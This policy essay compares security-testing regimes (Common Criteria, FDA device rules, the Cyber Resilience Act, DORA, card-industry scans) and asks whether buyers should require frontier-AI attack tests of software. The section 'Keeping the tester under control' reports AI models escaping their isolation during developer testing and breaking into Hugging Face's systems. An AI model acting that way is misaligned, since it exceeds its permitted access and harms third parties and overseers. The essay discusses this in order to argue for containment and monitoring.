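*Graph of Effort* (2025) proposes scoring the effort of using AI at each step of an attack, then using the lowest of those scores for the whole vulnerability. This seems backwards, since the rate-limiting step is more likely to be one that stays hard even with AI.

Certification authorities could correct the points without a new law. The manual describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and lets authorities adjust them for particular technologies. Until they do, an old rating mostly describes the attackers of the year it was made. Evaluators can also use agents, and will probably find working attacks they would otherwise have missed. If they rate those attacks honestly, many more products should fail.

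The scheme is already changing for other reasons, as laboratories move to the 2022 version of the standard. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), they can't start American-type evaluations under the previous version after 31 December 2026.

### Has certification made products safer?

FCW's *GAO* (2006) reports that the US Government Accountability Office criticised the American body that runs the scheme for offering no evidence that certification improved security. A Cisco executive complained in the same article that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), the head of product certification at Symantec, which sold security software to the government, admitted, "We're just going through the motions." These complaints come partly from companies that disliked paying for evaluations, so they are weaker evidence than data on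 the products themselves.

The best such data comes from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote software to check 5,356 certificates against the US National Vulnerability Database. They found 3,114 vulnerabilities in 362 certified products, or about 7 percent of the certificates. The other 93 percent aren't necessarily secure, because the software could match only 684 certificates with any product in the database. More than half of those 684 had a recorded vulnerability, but the rate for certified products in general is probably lower, since a product is more likely to be in the database if somebody has found a flaw in it.

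About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, so an evaluator who mainly searches public sources can't be expected to find them. The other 41 percent were public beforehand, which looks worse. Some of these may be matching errors, since about one match in ten was wrong, and others may lie outside the part of the product that the laboratory examined. But one seller's product was certified with three publicly known flaws, which the seller fixed only three years later.

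Janovsky and colleagues found hardly any relationship between the strictness of a product's vulnerability analysis and its number of vulnerabilities. The correlation was −0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation with the average severity of the vulnerabilities was stronger, at −0.34. Perhaps strict evaluations catch the worst flaws and miss many of the others. The makers of strictly evaluated products may also have been more careful to begin with, or those products may be simpler. The study doesn't compare certified products with uncertified ones, and its data can't include flaws that a seller fixed because an evaluator found them.

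This part of the study also leaves out smartcards, because the database records very few of their flaws. One serious flaw it does record is ROCA, a weakness in how certain chips generated cryptographic keys, which researchers disclosed in 2017. Sixteen certified smartcards had it, and Patel notes that it affected chips certified to resist attackers with High potential. Estonia had issued identity cards with vulnerable chips, and its government learned of the problem shortly before an election in which people could use those cards to vote online.

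Sellers choose and pay the laboratory, which is the conflict of interest Anderson complained about. Patel's account of the work shows that this conflict matters most in the search for unknown flaws. The rules prescribe each test of ordinary security features step by step, but they have no such list for unknown flaws, so the depth of that search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. One PIN-entry device for card payments passed an evaluation even though researchers could defeat it with a paperclip, because nobody had thought of such a cheap attack. An AI attack test would be just as open-ended.

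Banks rely on similar certificates. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) trace most of the banking industry's security certification to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense. In their Light Blue Touchpaper summary of the article, they argue that certifiers' failure to follow that report's recommendations helps explain why flaws in certified banking systems went unnoticed for so long.

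The cost of evaluation makes these problems worse. Patel estimates that an evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years. The resulting certificate covers one version in one configuration. When the seller releases a security patch, a customer must either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers now know about. Certificates can be extended to minor updates, but attackers move faster than that procedure. A $20,000 search by an AI model is cheap enough to repeat for important updates, which may be its biggest advantage over the existing scheme.

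### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve many medical devices before a company can sell them, so it can refuse an insecure one. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) dates the binding cybersecurity requirements to a December 2022 law. The requirements cover any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this broadly enough to include a device with a USB port.

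The law requires the manufacturer to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities after the sale, to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and to list the software components. It doesn't mention penetration tests. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, FDA guidance last reissued on 3 February 2026, asks manufacturers to submit a report on each penetration test that covers its scope, length, methods and findings, along with the testers' expertise and independence from the developers. If an outside company did the testing, the FDA wants the original report. The manufacturer must also justify any decision to postpone fixing a flaw or leave it unfixed.

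Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding but advises companies to follow it. A manufacturer may show in another way that its device is secure, but it has to convince the FDA, which wrote the guidance. In practice, the guidance is probably the closest thing in American law to a compulsory attack test before sale.

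The manufacturer works out, without a points scale, who might attack the device and what harm they could do, including harm to many patients at once if, say, every bedside monitor on a network restarted together. The FDA also says security testers should be less forgiving than other testers, because an attacker may deliberately trigger a bug that a company could otherwise reasonably ignore because it would almost never occur by chance.

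The FDA recommends further tests after release, at intervals that depend on the risk, "e.g., annually". It also asks manufacturers to record what share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took, and how long it took to reach devices in use. Industry-wide averages of these figures would be a good test of whether the rules work. The guidance does not compare break-ins before and after the rules took effect, so the case for them so far depends on their design.

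### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has passed a much broader law, the Cyber Resilience Act. It covers products with digital elements that connect to another device or a network, which McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* calls "a broad category of software and hardware products". Companies that break the rules can face fines, recalls and a ban from the EU market, according to TechTarget.

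Only part of the EU Cyber Resilience Act applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) puts the deadline for the first warning at 24 hours. These reports could eventually provide a better count of exploited flaws than security companies can compile from attacks on their own customers and decoys. The rules on the products themselves, including the assessment of new ones, apply from 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026).

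From then on, a manufacturer must not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must test the product's security regularly. Most manufacturers will assess their own products. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains that some products that are especially important for security may need to be assessed by an independent body before sale. Governments have been able to designate those bodies since June 2026.

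The word "known" could discourage manufacturers from looking for vulnerabilities. A $20,000 search with a frontier model might turn a product with no known vulnerabilities into one with thirty, which the manufacturer would then have to deal with before selling it. The duty to test is supposed to prevent companies from avoiding this work by searching less, but its value depends on how thorough a test has to be, and the technical standards that will specify this are unfinished. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) calls them the most important missing part of the law and reports that the European Commission proposed in July to give their drafters two more months. If the standards required a search with a capable AI model, the Act would come close to putting the proposal into effect across Europe without new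 legislation.

### Banks that pay people to attack them

Financial supervisors take a different approach and require tests of the firms that use the software. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, supervisors select the most important financial firms, and each must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least once every three years. Testers first study which groups would be likely to attack the firm and how those groups operate. They then imitate those groups for at least twelve weeks, attacking the live systems behind the firm's most important services while most of its staff don't know about the test.

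The firm pays the testers, as in Common Criteria, but a supervisor approves the scope and monitors the test. A firm that uses its own staff must hire outside testers for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outside testers. These rules don't remove the conflict of interest, but a bank has less reason than a seller to want an easy test, because a real attack would harm the bank itself.

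Britain's CBEST, which the Bank of England introduced in 2014, works in much the same way. Regulators choose the firms, and accredited companies provide intelligence about attackers and carry out the test attacks. Basic problems such as missing patches and weak passwords keep appearing in the Bank's published summaries of the findings. The summaries don't compare successful attacks on tested and untested firms, so they don't show how many break-ins the tests prevent.

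Threat-led tests are easier to adapt to AI than a fixed scale is. If criminals start using agents, the next team of testers can use them too, without anyone having to rewrite a table of points. But three years is a long time between tests when a new model can change attackers' abilities within months.

These tests come after a bank has bought its software, and they examine the bank's whole defence more than any one product. They can still cover suppliers, because DORA lets several financial firms arrange a pooled test of a technology supplier they share, with one firm directing it. This resembles the arrangement in which buyers split the cost of one good test, but it applies only to financial firms and only once they depend on the supplier.

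### Card payments and the choice of scanner

In the card industry, large private companies impose security tests. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed a council that sets security standards for businesses handling card payments (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019, *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*). Depending on how a business handles cards, it may need a scan of its internet-facing systems every three months by a company the council has approved, and a penetration test every year and after major changes. The scan is automatic and looks mainly for known weaknesses. Because it tests systems already in use, it is weak evidence of whether the software was safe to buy.

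Rahaman and colleagues tested six of the scanners. None fully followed the council's own guidelines, and they certified merchants that still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers then built a simple scanner, ran it on 1,203 shopping websites, and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. A violation doesn't mean that a site was attacked or broken into, but the rule was supposed to catch these problems and evidently didn't.

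Merchants choose their scanning company, and in 2007 the founder of one, Jeremiah Grossman of WhiteHat Security, described the result to eWeek's *Security Experts*. He said some customers wanted to argue about how severe their flaws were because they needed to pass, so WhiteHat sent them to another company that it expected to pass them. The anecdote is old and comes from a firm with an interest in looking stricter than its rivals, but it fits what Rahaman and colleagues measured twelve years later.

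Card companies have more power over shops than almost any software buyer has over a seller, since few shops can afford to refuse cards. If card companies couldn't get reliable tests by approving a list of scanning companies, a group of software buyers is unlikely to do better the same way. Buyers would address the problem more directly by assigning the tester themselves or having a second tester check a sample of the results.

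### The American retreat

After a 2021 executive order by President Biden, the US government tried to use its buying power to improve software security. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told them to obtain signed statements from software producers that they followed stated security practices. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) calls this a self-attestation. The form included a promise to check for vulnerabilities with automated tools or something comparable before each release. It didn't require an outsider to attack the product, so it was much weaker than the proposal.

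OMB withdrew even this requirement on 23 January 2026. In January 2025, just before leaving office, Biden had ordered officials to start writing the attestation into the government's general purchasing rules. The Trump administration dropped that plan in June 2025, which many companies took as a sign that it disliked the attestation itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

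Vought's (2026) memorandum rescinding the secure software attestation requirement, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, accepts that agencies "must rely on hardware and software producers" to make products secure, but leaves each agency head responsible for what runs on the agency's network. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), OMB justified the change by saying that the old policy had distracted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware.

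Both criticisms are reasonable, but neither is an argument against testing. It is crude to ask the maker of a calendar app for the same promises as the maker of a firewall, and a buyer can't tell from a signature whether the product is any good. Agencies must still keep inventories of their software and hardware and develop their own policies for judging them, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). They may keep using the attestation form. An agency could presumably ask for an AI attack test under the new policy. But if each agency sets its own policy, the government may duplicate tests and lose much of its bargaining power.

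The memorandum withdrew the attestation, but the FDA's requirements and the demand for Common Criteria certificates in national security systems remain, because they rest on separate rules.

### Before the sale or afterwards

Common Criteria and the medical-device rules call for attack testing before sale, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require security testing before sale from December 2027. DORA, CBEST and the card rules cover testing of systems already in use. Of these, only Common Criteria routinely has an outside laboratory attack the product before sale.

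| Rule | Who tests | Attacker in mind | Test before sale? | Tests afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A laboratory that the seller pays | A band on the points scale, often Basic | Yes, if the buyer requires a certificate | Only to extend or renew the certificate |
| US medical-device rules | The manufacturer or a company it hires | Whoever the manufacturer's own analysis identifies | Yes in practice, through non-binding guidance | Recommended, for example every year |
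| Cyber Resilience Act | Usually the manufacturer | Depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment | From December 2027 | Regularly, from December 2027 |
| DORA | Mostly outside testers, under a supervisor | Groups likely to attack that firm | No | At least every three years |
| CBEST | Accredited companies, under regulators | Groups likely to attack that firm | No | When regulators ask |
| Payment-card rules | Approved scanning companies and penetration testers | For scans, someone using known weaknesses | No | Scans every three months, penetration tests every year |
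| US software attestation, withdrawn in January 2026 | The seller, with its own tools | None specified | Only the seller's signed promise | Only the seller's signed promise |

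## Who has asked for testing with frontier AI, and what do they ask?

Governments, financial supervisors and AI companies have urged organisations to search their systems for flaws with AI, or at least to prepare for attackers who will. Nobody appears to have publicly proposed requiring that software be tested against AI attacks before purchase. The closest proposal is from the think tank CSIS, which wants the American government to set minimum security requirements for all the software it buys. Almost every other request is weaker, and most concern the organisations that run software rather than the companies that sell it.

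### The nearest thing to a legal duty

In CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams ask Congress for a law "requiring—or at least incentivizing—vulnerability identification and patching". They don't say who would have to comply, but they describe a thorough diagnosis of government and civilian networks, which suggests that the duty would fall on whoever runs a network. In that case, a hospital would have to search its own systems, but the company that sold it a booking program might have no new duty.

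Their plan for government purchases comes closer to asking for testing with frontier AI. The White House would ask the companies in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, to help federal agencies write baseline requirements for business software. Six months after the requirements were ready, OMB would apply them to all software that the government or a federal contractor buys, and it would update them regularly.

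This would reverse OMB's January 2026 decision to let each agency set its own policy. With a single baseline, the government could again bargain as one large customer.

CSIS doesn't say whether the baseline would include an AI attack test. Elsewhere in the report, Kuntz and Williams suggest that AI systems could act as "automated red teams" (a red team attacks a system with its owner's permission). If the government added that to the baseline, the result would be very close to the proposal, but they don't link automated red teams to the baseline. They are much firmer about AI models and would require a government review before the release of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

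They also concede that the best results from AI-enabled defence still come from controlled or pilot settings, so the government has a reason to start with a few kinds of software before applying a requirement to everything it buys.

A bigger worry is who would write the requirements. The Glasswing companies know more than most officials about what a frontier model can find, but those that sell software would have an incentive to favour requirements that their own products already meet and smaller rivals' products don't. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funded the report, and Google sells both AI models and business software. The recommendation may still be right, but the government would need advice from people who don't sell to it.

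Another think tank, IAPS, discusses piloting AI-enabled penetration testing in its report *Preparing for Offensive Cyber Agents*. A pilot would be a sensible first step, but it wouldn't require sellers to test their software.

The Record reports that CISA now requires federal agencies to use a triage system to decide whether they must patch certain known vulnerabilities in less than three days. This should help against attackers who build exploits from patches, but it doesn't require anyone to look for unknown flaws.

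### American tests of AI models

The American measures that mention testing mostly concern AI models and their developers, not the software that others sell. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework, completed by August 2026, for checking whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. The commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September cover their own safety practices. The main bills before Congress, such as the FRONTIER Act, also concern models and their developers. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a Democratic congressman wanted to add rules on containing models to that bill.

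A partial exception is a Treasury clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Participation is voluntary, and CSIS says the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate finding, confirming and fixing software vulnerabilities.

### How a preference becomes a condition of sale

*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes three ways federal purchasing could make companies submit their AI models for otherwise voluntary testing. All three would work just as well for testing ordinary software against AI attacks.

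The first is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Sellers had to document that their products complied, and other large customers began asking for the same documents. Many sellers found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to keep a separate version for the government. If requirements for AI attack tests had the same effect, a dental practice could benefit from them even though it couldn't impose them itself.

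The second is executive action. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as OMB guidance. It soon became a practical requirement for selling those services to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law.

The third needs no general rule, because an agency can make a test a minimum condition for winning a contract or give extra credit to sellers who have done one. Suppose two companies bid to supply a payroll system and the one with a recent AI attack test wins narrowly. The loser will probably spend $20,000 on a test before its next bid, although nobody has ordered it to. Tillipman thinks such advantages are often more powerful at first than formal conditions, and can later become formal conditions themselves.

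She also argues that federal risk frameworks outlast the administrations that create them, but this is not always true. OMB's software attestation requirement lasted less than four years, and a testing requirement that existed only in a memorandum could disappear the same way.

Requirements scattered across thousands of contracts are also hard for outsiders to see or challenge. For AI models, Tillipman would publish a common testing method, accredit independent assessors and keep only the sensitive details secret. This would suit software too, since sellers could learn the standard they had to meet without seeing every attack in advance. But accreditation wouldn't be enough if sellers could still choose their own assessor, as they do under Common Criteria.

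### What supervisors expect of banks

Financial supervisors usually have no direct power over a software company, but they can put pressure on the banks that buy from it.

The most demanding published expectation comes from APRA (2026), which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds. It examined a group of large firms in late 2025 and found gaps in how thoroughly they tested their security. In an April 2026 letter, it listed automated vulnerability discovery and penetration testing among the measures it expects. It also wants "robust security testing across AI‑generated code, software components and libraries". Libraries are ready-made code that programmers reuse, often from outside the company, so a bank would have to test at least some software it didn't write. Firms that manage AI risks badly could face enforcement.

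In the letter, APRA asks for much less than the proposal does. It doesn't tie these tests to a purchase, and it treats AI as one optional way to find and fix flaws. It also places the duty on the bank. A bank that finds a flaw in a program it has already bought still has to persuade the seller to fix it, when the bank's bargaining power is weakest.

Banks that buy the same product would also repeat each other's work. Australian regulators held nine meetings in June and July 2026, attended by more than 380 organisations, according to APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026). (ASIC regulates the country's companies and financial markets.) Participants named supplier checks as something the industry could do together. But competitors who share commercially sensitive information may break competition law, so APRA and ASIC advise firms to apply for an exemption where there is a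 risk. Anyone designing a shared test for buyers would have to address this legal risk early.

British authorities ask for less. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, warned that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They said firms should manage the resulting risks from suppliers and open-source software (whose code anyone can use and inspect), and be ready to fix large numbers of flaws that outsiders find.

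The FCA and its partners tell banks to know what software they depend on and to fix problems quickly, but not to reject untested software. A strict supervisor could read this as requiring an AI attack test, but the FCA and its partners state that they don't intend to introduce new expectations.

The Reserve Bank of India has also urged financial firms to strengthen safeguards in their own and their suppliers' systems, according to BSA, a trade body for software companies. BSA wants India's government to put security ahead of rules that favour local products when it buys technology. Security is a good reason to choose a product, but this change would also help foreign companies sell in India. Sellers who want governments to choose products for their security should find it hard to object to a fair test of it.

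### What buyers put in contracts

Most contracts between companies are private, so some large buyers may already demand AI attack tests. The little published evidence doesn't suggest that such terms are common. APRA found that contracts for AI services often hadn't kept up with how firms used those services, and had few specific terms on audit rights or changes to the model. If large banks hadn't secured the right to inspect their AI suppliers, they probably hadn't secured much stronger rights over their ordinary software, but this is only an inference, and banks have been buying ordinary software for much longer.

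Some large buyers have at least publicly supported the idea of asking for better security in what they buy. In August 2026 more than 120 organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that tells every organisation to "raise the security bar for what you buy, build, and deploy". OpenAI's list of signatories includes Citi, Capital One, U.S. Bank, BBVA, Visa, Mastercard and General Motors, and major sellers such as Microsoft, Oracle and SAP.

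A group like this could change the market without a regulator if its members put the same test into their next contracts. The letter doesn't commit them to this or explain how strict the test should be. Its request for continuous testing against frontier AI is more specific, but it is addressed to cybersecurity companies and technology partners and concerns their defences. OpenAI, Anthropic and many of the other signatories also sell the models and services that organisations would need to follow the advice.

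The signatories suggest using cheaper models to cover as much as possible and saving frontier models for the hardest problems. A rule requiring the newest model for every line of code would probably waste money, since older and open-weight models can already find many flaws.

### Six questions for a seller

A buyer who can't demand a test can still ask what the seller has done. In SecurityWeek's *Frontier AI*, Joshua Goldfarb, who works for the technology company F5, suggests six topics to raise with security vendors. Put as questions, they are roughly these:

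1. Which AI companies do you work with, and what exactly do you do with them?
2. Which of their models do you use?
3. How much of the work of finding and fixing flaws have you really automated?
4. How do you prepare your code so that the model gives good results?
5. How many real flaws have you found, how many false alarms were there, and how long did fixes take?
6. How do you confirm that a flaw is real and that the fix works without causing new problems?

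A buyer could ask almost any software vendor these questions. Goldfarb includes the first partly because some vendors claim to work with AI companies when they may not. Dishonest vendors could also give false answers to the other five. If buyers can't tell how secure a product is, they generally can't tell how carefully the vendor searched it for flaws either, so the answers have some of the weakness of a signed attestation.

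The fifth question is the most useful, but the answer is easy to misread. A seller that reports 300 flaws may have a terrible product or may have searched a good one thoroughly, so the number is hard to interpret without the date and budget of the search.

The six topics in SecurityWeek don't include an outside tester's report or permission for the buyer to test the product. A buyer could reasonably ask for the original report of any outside test, as the FDA does for medical devices, and might learn more from a seller's refusal than from a polished answer about automation.

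Official lists of questions for sellers tend to be about AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), for example, has an appendix of security questions for AI vendors. A customer may therefore get more official help questioning the seller of an AI chatbot than the seller of a payroll program, although attackers can use AI against either product.

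### Fix the basics first

National cyber agencies mostly give advice. In June 2026 the NSA and its Five Eyes partners wrote that organisations using AI in their security work can find vulnerabilities earlier and improve the quality of their software. They added that "success will not come from having the most tools" and put security basics first. They also called on industry leaders, "including vendors", to act, but didn't ask vendors for a particular test.

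Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators must be able to use advanced American models to find flaws before adversaries do, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. He wants them to have access and support, but he doesn't propose requiring sellers to look for the flaws.

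Australia and Britain seem to disagree about how much governments need frontier models. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes official advice that Australian agencies don't need the most advanced models for effective defence and should fix long-neglected basics. AICD, the Australian institute for company directors, gives directors similar guidance, recommending rapid patching and continuous, repeatable checks for known weaknesses.

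In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that he and two other ministers would lead the "urgent use of frontier AI capabilities" to find weaknesses in government systems. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that earlier internal hackathons had used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, and that officials then had them patched. Narayan also said that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. That service and the hackathons are different programmes, so the faster repairs aren't evidence that frontier models help.

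The two governments may both be right. Agencies with missing patches or weak passwords, like those on the FortiGate firewalls, should fix these first. A frontier model is more useful to an organisation that has already done so and can change the code when the model finds a flaw. Only the seller can change the code of most purchased software, which is another reason to ask sellers to search for flaws before they sell.

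Britain's plans concern systems the government already runs. Narayan also promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create legal duties. As Muncaster describes them, these include reporting serious AI incidents and near misses and reducing AI-driven risk in essential services. They don't include an AI attack test before purchase. Even so, an executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has already warned against "heavy-handed regulation", so a compulsory test would probably meet more resistance.

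### Keeping the tester under control

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, thinks lawmakers should start with established security practice. It is concerned about a series of incidents in which AI models broke into real organisations while their developers were testing them. In one, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI research.

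Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue in *EFF to Lawmakers* that stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face incident. They say new laws should close the gaps that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with public security. McKinney and Python (2026) argue similarly in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that AI companies neglected basic precautions and failed to detect most of the incidents until long afterwards.

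OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments for binding rules that would require AI developers, services that host models, businesses that build products on them and the people who use those products to secure the systems they control. OpenAI published this in October 2026, after its models had caused the Hugging Face incident, so it had an interest in spreading the responsibility. Still, a careless business that gives an agent access to its network can do damage even if the developer did everything right.

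The EFF criticizes AI developers, not the makers of payroll programs, but its criticism matters for the proposal because an AI attack test is the same kind of exercise, in which a tester gives a capable model a target and tells it to break in. Compulsory testing would add thousands of these tests, many run by companies with less experience than OpenAI or Google. If one test in a thousand broke into a stranger's systems, a hypothetical rate, 10,000 tests a year would cause about ten break-ins. Because of this risk, a testing rule would also need rules on isolating and monitoring the agent.

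### Makers who test their own products

Some sellers already use restricted models to search their own software for flaws, though no law requires it. According to CSIS, when Anthropic and OpenAI developed models with strong hacking skills in early 2026, they first offered them only to trusted companies and parts of the US government. They wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable models.

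At first, Project Glasswing gave only about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla's experience with Firefox shows that early access can be very valuable to a software maker, but it doesn't show whether the makers in Glasswing fixed most of what they found.

In April 2026 OpenAI began expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Participants must pass verification, and those in higher tiers receive GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specialised model. The company rejected both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few selected organisations, arguing that attackers were already using AI. It also planned to reach more defenders through security providers and industry bodies, which should suit small software companies without security staff.

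Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) explains that the level of access depends on who the user is and what they want to do. Under a related programme called Daybreak, OpenAI gives verified defenders models that refuse fewer requests, in exchange for stricter checks, limits on what they may test and closer oversight. One of Daybreak's advertised uses is finding and fixing vulnerabilities "before software ships", which is the purpose of an AI attack test. The first participants described in OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* include open-source security teams, vulnerability researchers and large companies.

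Wide access makes a testing rule more practical, because a government can hardly require thousands of sellers to use a model that only 50 organisations can get. It also makes misuse more likely, since a criminal may get past the checks or steal a verified user's account. Because the programmes are voluntary, companies that would rather not know about flaws in their software don't apply, and those are the sellers a rule would mainly be for.

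Outside the United States, access may depend on politics too. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked foreign testing bodies from using frontier models, and that Britain's AI Security Institute resumed its tests only in the autumn of 2026. The institute was testing the models themselves, but if a British or European rule required software to be tested with American models, a similar block could prevent those tests. Regulators could allow open-weight models instead, but the tests would miss some flaws that a frontier model would find.

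## What would a passed test tell the buyer?

A buyer learns from a passed AI attack test that one model, on one budget, tested one version of the product on one date and found no serious flaw that the seller has left unfixed. That is useful, but it does not come close to showing that the software is secure.

### A pass goes out of date

Even if the seller never changes the code, a pass loses value as models improve. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Suppose a product had 100 flaws like those in the test. In early 2025 a model would have found fewer than 20, and a seller who fixed them all could honestly have advertised a pass. A 2026 model would find more than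 65 of the remaining flaws.

Recent models have also found flaws in software that experts have examined for decades. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of Claude's discoveries lists a critical flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and serious flaws in Linux, the PostgreSQL database and the nginx web server. It also lists flaws in ClamAV and Suricata, programs for detecting attacks. In October, *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) described a search of 25 projects that led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

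These programs had been through years of human review and older automated checks, so the discoveries mainly show what those methods missed. CyberGym is more direct evidence that a new model finds flaws an earlier one missed, but it is only a benchmark.

Anthropic is shortening the time it waits between reporting a flaw to a software maker and publishing the details. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company explains that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another", but it doesn't publish a figure for how often this happens.

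Other people do seem to be finding some of the same flaws as Anthropic. A review by VulnCheck found several that somebody had apparently fixed before Anthropic reported them, and the security company AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic's report. In VulnCheck's later *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity also cites the rise in duplicates in Anthropic's records, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. That rise is not evidence of other people's discoveries, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own.

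Software should be retested at each release to cover new code, but a pass also needs an expiry date, because a stable product may go two years without a major release while models improve several times. The signs that flaws get rediscovered also make retesting more worthwhile, since the seller would be fixing flaws that attackers are likely to find.

### Finding outruns fixing

Retesting achieves little if nobody fixes what the tester finds. The best public record of this problem is the ledger Anthropic keeps for Project Glasswing, which lists flaws its models found in open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by 2 November the ledger showed 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, the people who look after a program.

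For the same date, Anthropic's dashboard instead lists 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported. The two sources nearly agree on how many flaws were reported, but differ on whether maintainers have fixed 4 percent or 12 percent of them. The ledger probably undercounts fixes, since VulnCheck itself has traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic's discoveries. Even if 12 percent is right, the backlog has grown quickly since May, when Openwall (2026) copied the dashboard's first totals.

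| Open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, reported flaws increased by about 21 a day and patched flaws by just over 3. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no more reports.

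Some of the backlog isn't dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings to maintainers without an independent check, so some won't be real flaws. Maintainers have also had little time to address the newest reports, but that doesn't explain most of the problem. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, only about 39 percent of those flaws would be patched more than five months later, leaving aside any that Anthropic has since removed as duplicates.

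The ledger also leaves out an important part of Glasswing, the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with the models and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Those companies can pay people to write patches, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft's October 2026 updates alone fixed more flaws than the company fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. September's total of nearly 1,000 was about ten times the normal monthly number. Microsoft credits language models for the number of discoveries. Nobody outside the company knows how many flaws it knows about but hasn't fixed.

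Customers then have to install the patches, and many test each one first in case it breaks something else. They were already falling behind before the recent surge. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix, and Verizon blames that increase for the slowdown, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

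So many minor patches could delay the few important ones. By mid-October 2026, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws that year, while only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on CISA's list in the same period.

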